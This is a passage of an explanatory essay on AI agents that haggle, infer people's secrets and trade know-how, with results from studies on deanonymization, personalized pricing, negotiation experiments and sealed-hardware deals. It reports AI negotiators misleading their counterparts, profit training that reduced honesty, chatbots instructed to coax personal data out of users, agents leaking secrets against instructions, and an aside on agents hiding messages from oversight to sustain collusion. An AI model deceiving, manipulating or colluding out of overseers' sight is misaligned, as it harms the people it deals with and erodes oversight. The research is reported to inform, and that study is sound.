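Ana's average gain falls from 10 to 2 even though she has disclosed nothing. The agent gains only 2, and the other 6 is lost because the agent now misses some sales when Ana's cost is 40. Inference about individuals therefore does not always increase the total gain. It recovered lost trades in the camera sale with bands, but here the agent was already buying every camera without it.

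Economists call Ben's effect on Ana a data externality. It also lowers the price of her data. Before Ben spoke, she would have needed about 10 on average to reveal her cost, and afterwards she needs only 2. Ben is in the same position if he expects Ana to talk, so both may sell their data for 2 each, although together they lose 20 of rent. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2022) describes how people whose information has already leaked through others have less reason to protect it, which makes data cheap and leads people to share too much.

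*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of a company that buys data from consumers and resells it. Because each person's data helps predict what others will do, the company can pay each person less. As the number of consumers grows, the company can end up with all the value of the information. One person's refusal to share may therefore protect very little.

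### Reading people from their words

Most people have left plenty of text online for an AI to infer from. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could work out traits such as location, income and sex from people's comments. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used them to identify people by name. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, summarised their posts, removed the names and links, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link to their own CVs are easier to find than most. In a harder test on partly redacted interviews, the agent identified 9 of 33 scientists, as far as the researchers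 could check by hand.

Newer models can sometimes identify an anonymous author from a single text, without searching. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference that had never been public. It named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by active Reddit users. When it reported a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

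Models recognise writers whose work was probably in their training data. Claude Opus 5.5 could not identify the writer of any of 91 stories by unfamiliar authors. People who have published little are therefore much safer from being identified for now. People who have published more cannot remove their writing from existing models by deleting old posts, and Desai and colleagues found that having an AI rewrite a text only partly hides who wrote it.

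A name can link an anonymous seller to years of purchases, complaints and job changes, so bargaining under a username, like Disney's anonymous land purchases, protects people only while their identity stays hidden. Knowing someone's name is still not the same as knowing their price limit, which neither team tried to measure.

An agent with too little data to infer a secret can ask for it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 502 people and 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. One set was harmless, and the other three told the chatbot to collect personal details by asking directly, by first giving useful answers, or by offering sympathy and sharing stories about other people. More than 90% of participants disclosed personal data to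 the malicious chatbots, compared with 24% of people who saw a voluntary form asking for similar details.

The sympathetic chatbots collected less personal information than the two blunter kinds, but people trusted them as much as they trusted the harmless ones. Participants also lied to them less. Of the 40 people the researchers caught giving false details, 33 had talked to one of the blunter malicious chatbots and 4 to a sympathetic one. The models were small by today's standards, with at most 70 billion parameters.

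People in the trial mostly revealed their age, hobbies and country, and less often their income or health. They had no money at stake in what they said, unlike a seller who knows that the other side wants a lower price. The trial still bears on the camera sale, because the limit on what clever haggling can achieve there holds only if the seller keeps the cost secret. An agent could gain more from a friendly conversation about why someone is selling than from any sequence of offers.

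### One firm's personal prices

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) measured what a firm can gain by inferring the most each customer will pay. ZipRecruiter, which matches job seekers with employers, was charging small employers $99 a month. In 2015 the researchers offered each of 7,867 new customers a price chosen at random from ten between $19 and $399. From the responses, they estimated how willingness to pay depended on facts customers entered at registration, such as their state, the type of job and the benefits offered.

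The best single price was $327, which would raise revenue per prospective customer by 55% over the $99 price. Setting a separate price for each customer would add another 19% to profit, which was nearly the same as revenue because serving one more customer cost the firm almost nothing. Learning about customers in general was therefore worth more to ZipRecruiter than telling them apart. Compared with the single price of $327, personal prices would be lower for 63% of customers but would cut customers' total surplus by 25% because, as in the camera sale, the losers would lose more in total than the others gained. The losers were mostly larger employers offering good benefits, and the highest personal price was $6,292.

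These figures come from a model, which the researchers then tested on new customers. Personal prices earned $41.59 per prospective customer, against $37.79 at a uniform $249. The difference was close to the model's prediction but fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. ZipRecruiter had capped personal prices at $499, partly because managers feared losing goodwill. In the model, this cap protected customers far better than their privacy did. With it, they would lose only about 2% of their surplus compared with the single price of $327, and the firm would still earn 8% more.

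Restricting the data had less predictable effects. Dubé and Misra tried 62 combinations of customer facts, and all of them left customers with less in total than the single price did. But some restrictions left customers worse off than letting the firm use everything. The firm could also partly guess a forbidden fact from the permitted ones, much as an agent can guess Ana's cost from Ben's. Even with all the facts, the firm earned only 30% as much from personal prices as it could have by knowing exactly how much each customer would pay. A far more capable AI with more data might narrow that gap, though Dubé and Misra doubted that any firm could close it, because much of what people buy is unpredictable.

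Customers can also respond through agents of their own. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent that infers what the product is worth to a buyer whose own agent has firm instructions. Suppose both sides agree that the buyer should keep 20% of the value. If the seller's agent puts the value at 100, it asks for 80. If the buyer's agent puts it at 90, it will pay at most 72, so there is no deal. Better inference can therefore backfire if it produces prices that the buyer's agent rejects or checks.

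Repeat business gives the stronger side another reason for restraint. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester in which customers who saw deep discounts on an item they had recently bought at full price placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. That could deter a shop that depends on regular customers, but it will not deter an agent buying one camera from a stranger.

### Offers as clues

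A buyer who delegates the bargaining can still reveal the most they would pay, because the delegate's behaviour is evidence of it. Delegates sometimes state a secret outright, but Alavi and Nozari (2026) found in *When Agents Shop for You* that they can also leak one without breaking any instruction. In 720 simulated conversations, one copy of an AI model shopped for headphones and another played the shop assistant. Half of the shoppers had a confidential budget between $50 and $500, while the others had only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile. A third copy then read each conversation and estimated the most that the customer would pay.

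When the shopper had a secret budget, the estimate rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar in it, but when the shopper had a description of the customer, the estimate rose by a dollar for each extra dollar the description was meant to suggest. It still rose by 93 cents after the researchers had another copy of the model remove every mention of who the customer was. A shopper that dwells on a $40 difference reveals a tight budget, whatever it says about itself. The same model played every role, and Alavi and Nozari wrote the descriptions to suggest particular budgets, so real customers may be harder to read. Still, the result suggests that people who want to protect a limit should tell their delegate a number and as little else as possible.

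An agent's offers can reveal its user's limit even if the agent never states it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent is negotiating a health-insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first, and if each later increase is also 40% of the one before, the offers will level off at about $3,017. The insurer can therefore estimate Alice's budget to within $20 from the offers alone, even if the budget is encrypted.

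Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 and trained three kinds of prediction program to infer the budget from the offers and their timing. A guess counted as correct if it was within 5% of the whole range on either side. That band covers a tenth of the range, which is comparable to the band of 10 in the camera sale. The programs were right about 83% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the middle. When Rani added random noise to the offers, mostly in the early rounds, accuracy fell to between 33% and 40%. The break-even accuracy in the camera sale was roughly 55%, so by that standard the original guesses would be well worth acting on, but the guesses from noisy offers might not be.

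The noise reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97% to 90%, and made talks take about 1.4 times as long. Rani also reports a slight rise in "utility", from 0.890 to 0.908, but this measure is the price paid divided by the budget, so a buyer like Alice would pay about 91% of her limit instead of 89%. With the most noise that Rani tried, the programs were right only 26.5% of the time, but the buyer paid 95% of the limit.

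All the negotiations were synthetic, and the programs analyzed them without taking part. A real opponent could make offers designed to test the limit. But the programs were given the entire negotiation, including the final price, so their inferences would have come too late for that deal and would be useful mainly in the next one.

The larger problem is the strategy Rani set out to protect. The simulated buyer raises its offers up to its budget if the talks last long enough, so it gives away most of the surplus even to an opponent that infers nothing. A buyer who decided in advance to offer $2,000, $2,300 and finally $2,500, budget permitting, would reveal only that the budget was at least $2,500. However, that buyer would lose every deal that needed a higher price.

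## What do experiments with AI negotiators show?

The agent in the camera sale makes perfect use of its information. Researchers have run tens of thousands of negotiations between real language models, and in some of them a model with more information earned less.

In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of the same model haggled over groceries such as a kilogram of rice. For the rice, a computer randomly drew the seller's minimum price from between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum from between $2.10 and $3.00, so there was always a surplus to share. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. They traded at the midpoint of the two prices as soon as the buyer's was at least as high as the seller's. If six rounds passed without a deal, both got nothing.

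The experiment had four conditions that varied who knew what. In one, both sides knew both limits. In another, neither knew the other's limit, only the range it came from. In the remaining two, one side knew both limits while the other knew only its own limit and the range. An informed seller has every advantage discussed so far, because it knows the buyer's limit while keeping its own secret. Each of five models played 80 negotiations per condition. The table shows average shares of the surplus in percent, counting failed negotiations as zero.

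| Model | Seller's share, both informed | Seller's share, neither informed | Seller's share, only seller informed | Buyer's share, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 28.7 | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6 | 45.8 | 28.1 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.5 | 51.0 | 32.7 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.9 | 56.0 | 40.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.6 | 59.6 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

The side that knew more got less than half in all ten cases. Comparing the second and third columns isolates the effect of learning the buyer's limit, which lowered sellers' share by 15 to 19 percentage points, whichever model they used. Comparing the first and third isolates the effect of keeping the seller's own limit secret when the seller knows the buyer's. Secrecy lowered the Sonnet seller's share by 19 points and the Qwen seller's by about 1.

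People in a similar position do better. In Camerer and colleagues' experiment, the informed players kept about 57% of the money when they reached a deal.

### Pulled towards the other side's number

Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side gives way to an extreme opening price, or anchor, set by the uninformed side. A buyer who knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10 has reason to open near the bottom of that range. The seller can see that a deal is possible and moves towards the buyer's price to get one. The experiment supports this explanation but did not test it, because it did not vary the opening prices.

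The informed models tried to mislead. Another model, GPT-5.2, read each transcript and scored the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). The averages were all between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 stands for claims that mislead without being technically false. The uninformed side was slightly trusting, yet it did better. A bluff could still work in a single negotiation. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller that would have taken $1.32 for a loaf of bread told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30 and sold at that price, getting 74% of the surplus.

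Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a related weakness in a more complicated deal. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, and their written reasoning showed that they usually understood it. But when only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal contract. The seller's fall is small enough that it could be chance, but the buyer's gain is less likely to be.

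Sellers used the list to work out what to give away, but conceding the buyer's preferred model or interior did not get them a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues then required each agent to name something it wanted in exchange before making an offer. This produced tidier proposals, but with informed agents the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

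In the grocery experiment, the seller has private information about how far the buyer can be pushed, while in the car experiment the seller knows only what the buyer likes. In both, a model could state the relevant fact correctly and still fail to use it in bargaining.

### When knowledge does pay

Unlike the grocery trade, the experiments in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) let one side make a final offer. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Two copies of a model took turns bargaining over one item, with a limit of two, four or six messages. With two messages, the first agent made a single offer and the second could only accept or reject it.

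When the seller made that single offer, telling it the buyer's limit raised its average gain in all ten models, compared with telling both sides only that a profitable deal existed. When the seller responded to an offer instead, the same knowledge left its gain unchanged or lower in nine of the ten. The theory implies this result, because someone who can only accept or refuse a price has no use for the other side's limit.

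GPT-5.1's results were close to the textbook predictions. When both sides knew each other's limits and the exchange was two messages long, its sellers took 97.3% of the surplus in completed deals if they made the offer and 0.4% if they received it. When both sides knew only that a deal was possible, sellers who made the offer took 68.8%. The reasoning used for the camera gives an average of about 69% for the best single offer in that position, if buyers' limits are evenly spread. The tested limits were slightly less even, so the match may be partly luck.

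Longer talks reduced the advantage of making the first offer in most models. With six messages and both limits known, GPT-5.1 sellers took 74.5% when they opened and 32.6% when they did not. GPT-6 Sol's deals were about as lopsided as a 98–2 split with two messages and closer to 70–30 with six. The advantage barely shrank for Grok 4.7, whose sellers still took 98.7% with six messages when they opened.

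Knowledge also helped in a one-shot auction in which three buyers and three sellers submitted sealed prices. Erdogan and colleagues gave exact values to only one side, and that side's share rose in all four models they tested. The grocery trade also used simultaneous prices, but over several rounds. The contrast fits the anchoring account, because a model that names only one price cannot drift towards an opponent's earlier price.

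When everyone in the auction knew everything, however, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so they missed deals that would have benefited both. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 64% of the possible gains, compared with 95% when they knew only how the participants ranked. Keeping information private can therefore protect the total gains as well as a person's own share, if exact knowledge would lead the other side to demand too much.

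### Patience outweighs the secret

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between a manufacturer's agent and a retailer's agent, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The retailer knew whether customers would want about 80 units or about 40, and the manufacturer thought the two equally likely. The agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Each side had an announced patience factor. Every extra round cut the value of a deal by 10% with a factor of 0.9, and by 60% with a factor of 0.4.

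The experiment's main factors together explained only 15% of the variation in how the parties split the surplus. Announced patience accounted for 90% of that 15%, the model's capability tier for 8% and the retailer's private demand for 2%. The demand figure is small because retailers with high and low demand ended up with similar shares, 56% and 51%. It does not measure the value of keeping demand private, since Liang and Xu never ran a version in which the manufacturer knew the demand.

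Many retailers revealed at once whether their demand was high or low. When they made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 78 units on average and those with low demand asked for 42. A retailer with high demand might gain by pretending to have low demand, but a classifier found signs of this in only about 14% of high-demand retailers' turns. Retailers who make the first offer also reveal their demand in the theoretical equilibrium that Liang and Xu used, so revealing it was not necessarily a mistake.

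The agents also split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts in every case. The retailer got 40% when it was much less patient, compared with a predicted 13%, and 71% when it was much more patient, compared with a predicted 91%. A party in a weak position seems to do better against today's models than it would against an ideal bargainer.

### Training for profit

Training can remove this gentleness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus. When they trained only the buyer and gave it both limits, it moved the price in its favour by 45% of the surplus.

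One trained seller's average deal was above the buyer's limit, the most it was supposed to pay, so the buyer, an untrained copy of the same model, lost money on average. The share of negotiations in which that seller closed a deal fell by 28 percentage points, but it still earned more than before training. Training lowered the honesty score in both roles, although nobody had rewarded deception. The language of the negotiators' messages hardly changed. In one exchange over a bag of salt, a trained seller wrote politely of a price that would benefit both parties, asked for $7.00, and got $6.50 from a buyer whose limit was $6.17.

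Training both sides against each other did not lead to fair splits. Prices shifted towards the seller in most conditions. When only one side knew both sides' limits, failed deals destroyed up to 14% of the surplus.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a larger buyer, with 30 billion parameters, on 802 real products. Neither side knew the other's limit. The buyer's reward was again its share of the surplus, with a heavy penalty for exceeding its limit. Before training, the buyer tended to open close to its limit. It soon learned to open very low, which led to a period of deadlock. It then learned to concede just enough and to argue for its price over several turns.

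On 128 products it had not seen, the trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in the deals it closed, up from 24% before training. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, took 44% against the same seller. With a budget of $56 for a $70 beauty product, the untrained model opened at $50 and raised its offer to $56 on its next turn, while the trained one opened at $10 and paid $30.

The trained buyer achieved these results against the kind of seller it had trained with. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, its average score fell from 0.77 to 0.41, where 1 would mean taking the whole surplus every time. A GPT-5.4 buyer scored 0.18 against the same seller. The trained buyer closed 75% of possible deals, compared with 91% for the GPT-5.4 buyer, so part of the trained buyer's method was to risk losing deals.

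Liu and colleagues also varied the seller's manner. The trained buyer still took 70% of the surplus in completed deals when the seller begged and 50% when it hurled insults, but only 13% when it stubbornly refused nearly every offer. Firmness may help a person facing a skilled agent more than eloquence, if the person can do without the deals that firmness loses.

Another project had less success at combining a good share of the surplus with a high rate of agreement. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. The winner made opening offers far from its limit and then conceded in measured steps. It had the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of deals. The most accommodating model did badly on both measures as a buyer.

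Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller Qwen models. Imitating example negotiations roughly doubled the models' share but made them lose more deals. Reinforcement learning recovered the deals but reduced the share somewhat. This trade-off arose partly because the reward did not distinguish between accepting a bad deal and walking away from one. A company with a better reward and more computing power would probably not face it for long.

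### People and their delegates

Untrained models are not obviously worse than people overall. In 2025 Crystal Qian and colleagues compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a game where players traded chips whose values were private. People and models made similar total gains. The models made cautious, generous offers that others seldom rejected, while people took more risks and paid more attention to fairness. A program that calculated its offers from probabilities earned the most, but other players often rejected its offers. Both models are old, and the study does not show how people would fare against a model trained like Liu and colleagues' buyer.

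In Project Deal, AI agents trading for Anthropic's employees closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total in a week, according to Erdogan and colleagues. Opus got better prices than Haiku, a smaller model, but participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06. The people Haiku represented apparently didn't notice that they had gotten worse prices.

A more capable model does not always get its user a better deal. Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 got more than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller, but capability predicted results poorly when they compared models from different companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% when it sold to those of OpenAI and Alibaba. In 19% of the deals struck by the weakest tier of models, one party agreed to lose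 money despite explicit instructions not to. This never happened when both agents were the same flagship model.

### What a delegate has to know

Erdogan and colleagues describe a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The buyer's AI agent needs to know the $1,000 limit so it can tell when to walk away, but that is also the figure the seller would gain most from learning. Sharing the limit with the agent therefore creates another way the limit can leak, even before anyone tries to infer it from the pattern of offers.

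AI agents often leak information they are supposed to protect. In 2025 Gurusha Juneja and colleagues published MAGPIE, a set of 200 tasks in which several agents must cooperate while each holds private information. Even when explicitly told to keep it private, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave away up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%. The tasks were difficult by design because the agents needed the private information to complete them, whereas a price limit is easier to leave out of a conversation.

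Yet a delegate can disclose a limit by offering it, even without saying that it is the limit. In one of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' trials, an untrained buyer whose limit for a bag of salt was $6.17 opened by offering $6.17. The seller asked for $5.50 at the same moment, so they traded at $5.84. A seller that could wait for the buyer's offer would have taken the whole surplus.

In the camera example, if a delegate revealed the seller's true cost in a third of sales, and the agent then offered exactly that amount, the seller's average gain from a single final offer would fall from 12.5 to 8.3. A seller who gave the delegate a minimum of 30 instead of the true 20 would limit the loss from leaks, but would miss any sale at a price between 20 and 30.

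A person can also misstate their patience to their own agent. Liang and Xu studied sellers who lost 30% of a deal's value with each round of delay. With seven of the nine models, these sellers would have earned more by having their agent act as if they lost only 10%. But the other agent was told the false figure as fact. In a real market it would have to guess, and it might learn to ignore such claims.

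### Whose side is the delegate on?

A delegate may also serve the company that builds it, which might take a commission on each sale, own the marketplace, or sell a similar agent to the other party. A commission rewards closing deals, and many models already do this too readily. Liu and colleagues found that untrained AI buyers often gave in within a few turns, revealed their limits or exceeded their budgets to secure an agreement. This behavior suits a company that is paid per sale, even if nobody intended it, and a customer would struggle to tell whether a delegate was disloyal or just too eager to agree.

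When Liang and Xu had models bargain against themselves, the buyer got 70% of the surplus on average with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. Liang and Xu do not know why the shares differ, and nothing suggests that the companies chose them. But a company could presumably train a model to favour buyers or sellers. People would be unlikely to notice such a tilt in an ordinary conversation, since detecting it would probably take hundreds of test negotiations.

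The conflict is sharpest when one company supplies both delegates, because that company then knows both parties' limits. Even without knowing either limit, the broker that Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed took half of the gains from the trades it allowed. A broker that knew both could offer each side a deal barely better than its limit and keep the rest.

The same information can be useful to a neutral mediator. In another of Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, agents traded bundles of goods, and a third copy of the model proposed the exchange, with instructions to maximise the total gain. When this mediator knew exactly what each side valued, it achieved close to the maximum. When the negotiators themselves had the same information, the results were worse than when they had only a ranking. The effect of private information therefore depends heavily on the goals of whoever holds it, so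 an agent's duties to its client, on which Anthropic was reportedly consulting law firms, matter as much as its skill.

### From these models to much stronger ones

The informed side's poor results are weak evidence about far more capable agents. They reflect how companies have trained general-purpose assistants to be agreeable, and a modest amount of training on profit reversed them in models much smaller than the best available. The newest models exploited a known limit even without special training when the rules let them make the only offer. Anyone who does well against an AI buyer today because it concedes too easily will probably lose that advantage once the buyer's owner cares enough about prices.

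Theory is a better guide to what would replace it, because no amount of training changes the calculation behind the camera seller's 12.5. Training does change how well an agent bluffs, waits and persuades, but the experiments provide little evidence of how well people would withstand those tactics. The trained agents faced only other models, which gave in to begging, anchors and confident claims in ways that may not resemble human weaknesses.

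The stubborn seller is the most useful evidence because it was no cleverer than the sellers that lost most of the surplus and had only been told to refuse. A much stronger agent could look for ways around such a refusal, for instance by finding another seller or working out that the first one needs the money. But arguing would not change the price if the seller had no power to change it.

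## Can know-how be offered for sale without being given away?

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a paradox in selling information. Buyers cannot judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have "in effect acquired it without cost". A used camera does not pose this problem, because a buyer can inspect it and hand it back.

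The clockmaker John Harrison faced the problem of selling know-how without giving it away. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way of finding longitude at sea. Harrison presented his first design in 1730, and in 1761 his watch passed a trial on a voyage to Jamaica. The Board of Longitude, which ran the prize, demanded a second voyage. In 1765 it offered him half of the prize for explaining how the watch worked, and the other half once other makers had shown they could copy it. Harrison explained the watch and received the first half, but the Board never paid the second. Parliament gave him most of the remainder in 1773, when he was 80 and had the support of King George III.

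*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses Harrison as its example and turns the paradox into a simple model. Suppose the building technician has worked out how to run old boilers on much less gas. The method would be worth 100 to an AI company that manages thousands of buildings, but the technician could make only 20 from it without the company. If the technician explains the method and then asks for money, the company can use it without paying. A technician who foresees this keeps the method secret and makes 20, while the company makes nothing and a surplus of 80 is lost.

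A patent or a non-disclosure agreement would help only if the technician could find out what the company was doing in its boiler rooms and afford to prove it in court. Fear of imitation also keeps some start-ups away from corporate investors.

### Paying for silence

An inventor with no legal protection can still make money by telling one buyer everything. Anton and Yao (2005) explain how this works in their 1994 "blackmail" model in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*. Suppose two companies compete to manage buildings. If only one has the boiler method, it gains 100. If both have it, each gains 35, because competition forces them to pass much of the saving on to customers.

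The technician explains the method to the first company for free. If the company then refuses to pay, the technician can sell the method to the second company, which would gain 35 from it. The first company's gain would then fall from 100 to 35. To prevent this, the first company pays the technician about 35 to keep quiet and keeps the other 65.

The technician's threat to sell the method to the second company is believable because both would profit, whereas a threat to reveal it out of spite might not be. The second company doesn't need to trust that the method works, because it can promise a share of the resulting profits and would pay nothing if the method were useless. The first company must also make its payment depend on remaining the only user, or the technician could collect from both. The scheme therefore needs courts to enforce contracts about profits, though not to protect the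 idea.

With only one possible buyer, the technician earns nothing by explaining the method, because there is nobody else to tell. With two, the threat to tell the rival is worth only what the rival would gain. If the second company's weaker AI could make just 5 from the method, the first would pay about 5, and the technician would do better to keep quiet and make 20 alone. Anton and Yao (2002) point out in *The Sale of Ideas* that the threat also fails if two users of an idea would compete away all their profits, because the second would then pay nothing for it.

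Anton and Yao do not discuss AI, but their model implies that if one developer's systems were so far ahead that nobody else could use a new idea, its inventor could no longer threaten to take it to a rival, however original it was.

Collusion would have the same effect. When the first company pays 35 for silence, the second gains nothing, so the first could instead pay the second 10 to refuse to deal with the technician, and save 25. Human managers might struggle to keep such a bargain, because the technician could tempt the second company by asking for only 15, leaving it a gain of 20. AI agents might find it easier. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a research plan from a British government funding agency, lists abilities that agents may have and people lack, such as reading each other's code, binding themselves verifiably to a future action and hiding messages from oversight. ARIA mostly wants to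 use these abilities for safe cooperation, but they would also help a cartel stop its members from cheating.

### Showing only a part

The Board of Longitude could test Harrison's watch at sea without opening it. Cryptographers have a more general tool, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The technician might use one to prove that the method cuts gas use by 30% in a standard simulation.

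Stephenson and colleagues see two drawbacks. First, buyers must know what proof to ask for. A buyer who wants a forklift might ask for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and end up with an elephant. Second, the proven fact may itself be valuable. During the Second World War, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have saved rival programmes from pursuing dead ends. This problem probably gets worse as the buyer becomes more capable. An AI that knows a 30% saving is possible can search for the method with confidence, and may soon no longer need the technician.

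An inventor can also give away part of an idea to show how good the rest is. In Anton and Yao's 2002 model, two companies are trying to develop a product that is worth 100 if only one of them succeeds and nothing if both do. Each has a 20% chance of success, which an inventor's know-how could raise to 60%. If the companies could verify this without learning the know-how itself, they would bid its price up to 40.

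Instead, the inventor publishes enough to give both companies a 50% chance of success, then sells the rest to one of them. Suppose the inventor can afford to risk 5. The contract pays the inventor 45 if the buyer alone succeeds, and the inventor pays 5 otherwise. With the rest of the know-how, the buyer has a 60% chance and its rival still has 50%, so the buyer alone succeeds 30% of the time. The inventor gains 0.3 × 45 − 0.7 × 5 = 10 on average. An impostor who knew only the published part could sign the same contract but would average 7.5, no more than they could earn honestly.

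The inventor has given away most of the idea to earn a quarter of what it was worth. The gain is also proportional to the stake, so an inventor who could risk only 1 would earn 2 on average, and one with no money would get nothing. Anton and Yao found in 2005 that someone who can patent one piece of an invention does better to sell that piece first, partly because the proceeds can serve as the stake for selling the rest. The blackmail approach requires no stake, so it suits poorer sellers.

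All this assumes the companies cannot work out the unpublished part themselves. A far more capable AI often might, and it would then have no reason to pay for it.

### Bargaining in a sealed room

The paradox would disappear if the buyer could look at the whole idea and then forget it, as software can by deleting what it has read. Stephenson and colleagues propose an arrangement called NDAI, after "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement), in which both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed area of a processor that is meant to keep code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed certificate showing which program is running inside.

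The technician and the company first decide whether to use the sealed environment. If either refuses, the technician keeps the method secret. If both agree, the company gives its agent a budget, and the technician gives a delegate the method. Inside the environment, the delegate explains the method in full, the company's agent works out what it is worth, and the two negotiate a price. If both accept, the program sends the method to the company and the money to the technician. If either declines, the program deletes the method and the whole conversation.

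Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the surplus evenly. If the seller could realise a fraction a of the idea's value alone, the surplus is the remaining 1 − a, and the seller's share of the full value is

a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2.

The technician could make a fifth of the value alone and therefore gets 60, compared with 35 from threatening to tell a rival and 20 from keeping quiet.

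The hardware lets the company see what it is buying, and it keeps the technician's disagreement payoff at 20 rather than zero after the method is revealed. It does not make the technician a better negotiator. The rest of the technician's 60 comes from being needed and from the assumed even split. If the company's AI could achieve half of the value without the technician, an even split would give the technician only 35, even if the hardware worked perfectly.

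### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

Sealed processors are not perfectly secure, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several cloud providers, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. Suppose k providers steal a secret worth W and share it equally. Let q be the chance that someone detects the theft, in which case each provider loses C in penalties and lost business. Stealing does not pay if each provider's expected gain is no larger than its expected loss:

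(1 − q) × W/k ≤ q × C, so W ≤ k × C × q/(1 − q).

(The condition displayed in the paper has pᵏ instead of q, where p is the chance of detecting a single breach. That would make larger conspiracies harder to detect, but the paper's solution and worked example use the correct quantity.)

The example has five providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret. A single breach has a 0.5% chance of detection. Stephenson and colleagues assume that conspiracies are much easier to detect, and set q at 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%. They estimate that a provider caught stealing would lose its share of the market for such services, worth $7.5 billion. The most valuable secret that the hardware can protect is then worth 0.138 × $7.5 billion, or about $1 billion.

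That is ample for a boiler method, but the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If conspiracies were no easier to detect than three separate breaches, q would be 1.5% and the limit about $340 million. If a very capable attacker reduced the chance of detecting a single breach to 0.1%, the original formula would give about $200 million. The limit also applies to the total value of everything the providers could steal at once, so a thousand inventors with secrets worth $2 million each would together exceed it. And an AI company that ran one of the clouds and wanted the idea might gain far more from a theft than an equal share.

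Three attacks published in 2025 made the hardware look even weaker. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, in which an attacker places a small, cheap device between a memory chip and the slot it plugs into. The attacker must also control the core of the machine's operating system. After about three minutes, nobody can rely on the sealed environment, even in the latest versions from all three chipmakers. Two slightly earlier attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked only on machines with an older type of memory.

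According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and TEE.fail observed encrypted data passing to and from memory and built a dictionary to translate repetitive parts of it back into plain text. Intel says such physical attacks remain outside the scope of its technology's protections. Schneier objects that secure enclaves, another name for these environments, are supposed to protect against exactly this threat.

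The technician's safety therefore depends on who owns the machine. An AI company that hosted the negotiation on its own servers would have the physical access these attacks require. If a neutral provider hosts it, the technician has to trust that provider's staff. Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding a "proof of cloud" to guard against physical access. ARIA considers secure hardware already practical but weaker than advanced cryptography, and recommends it mainly where little money is at stake.

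### Agents that misjudge where they are

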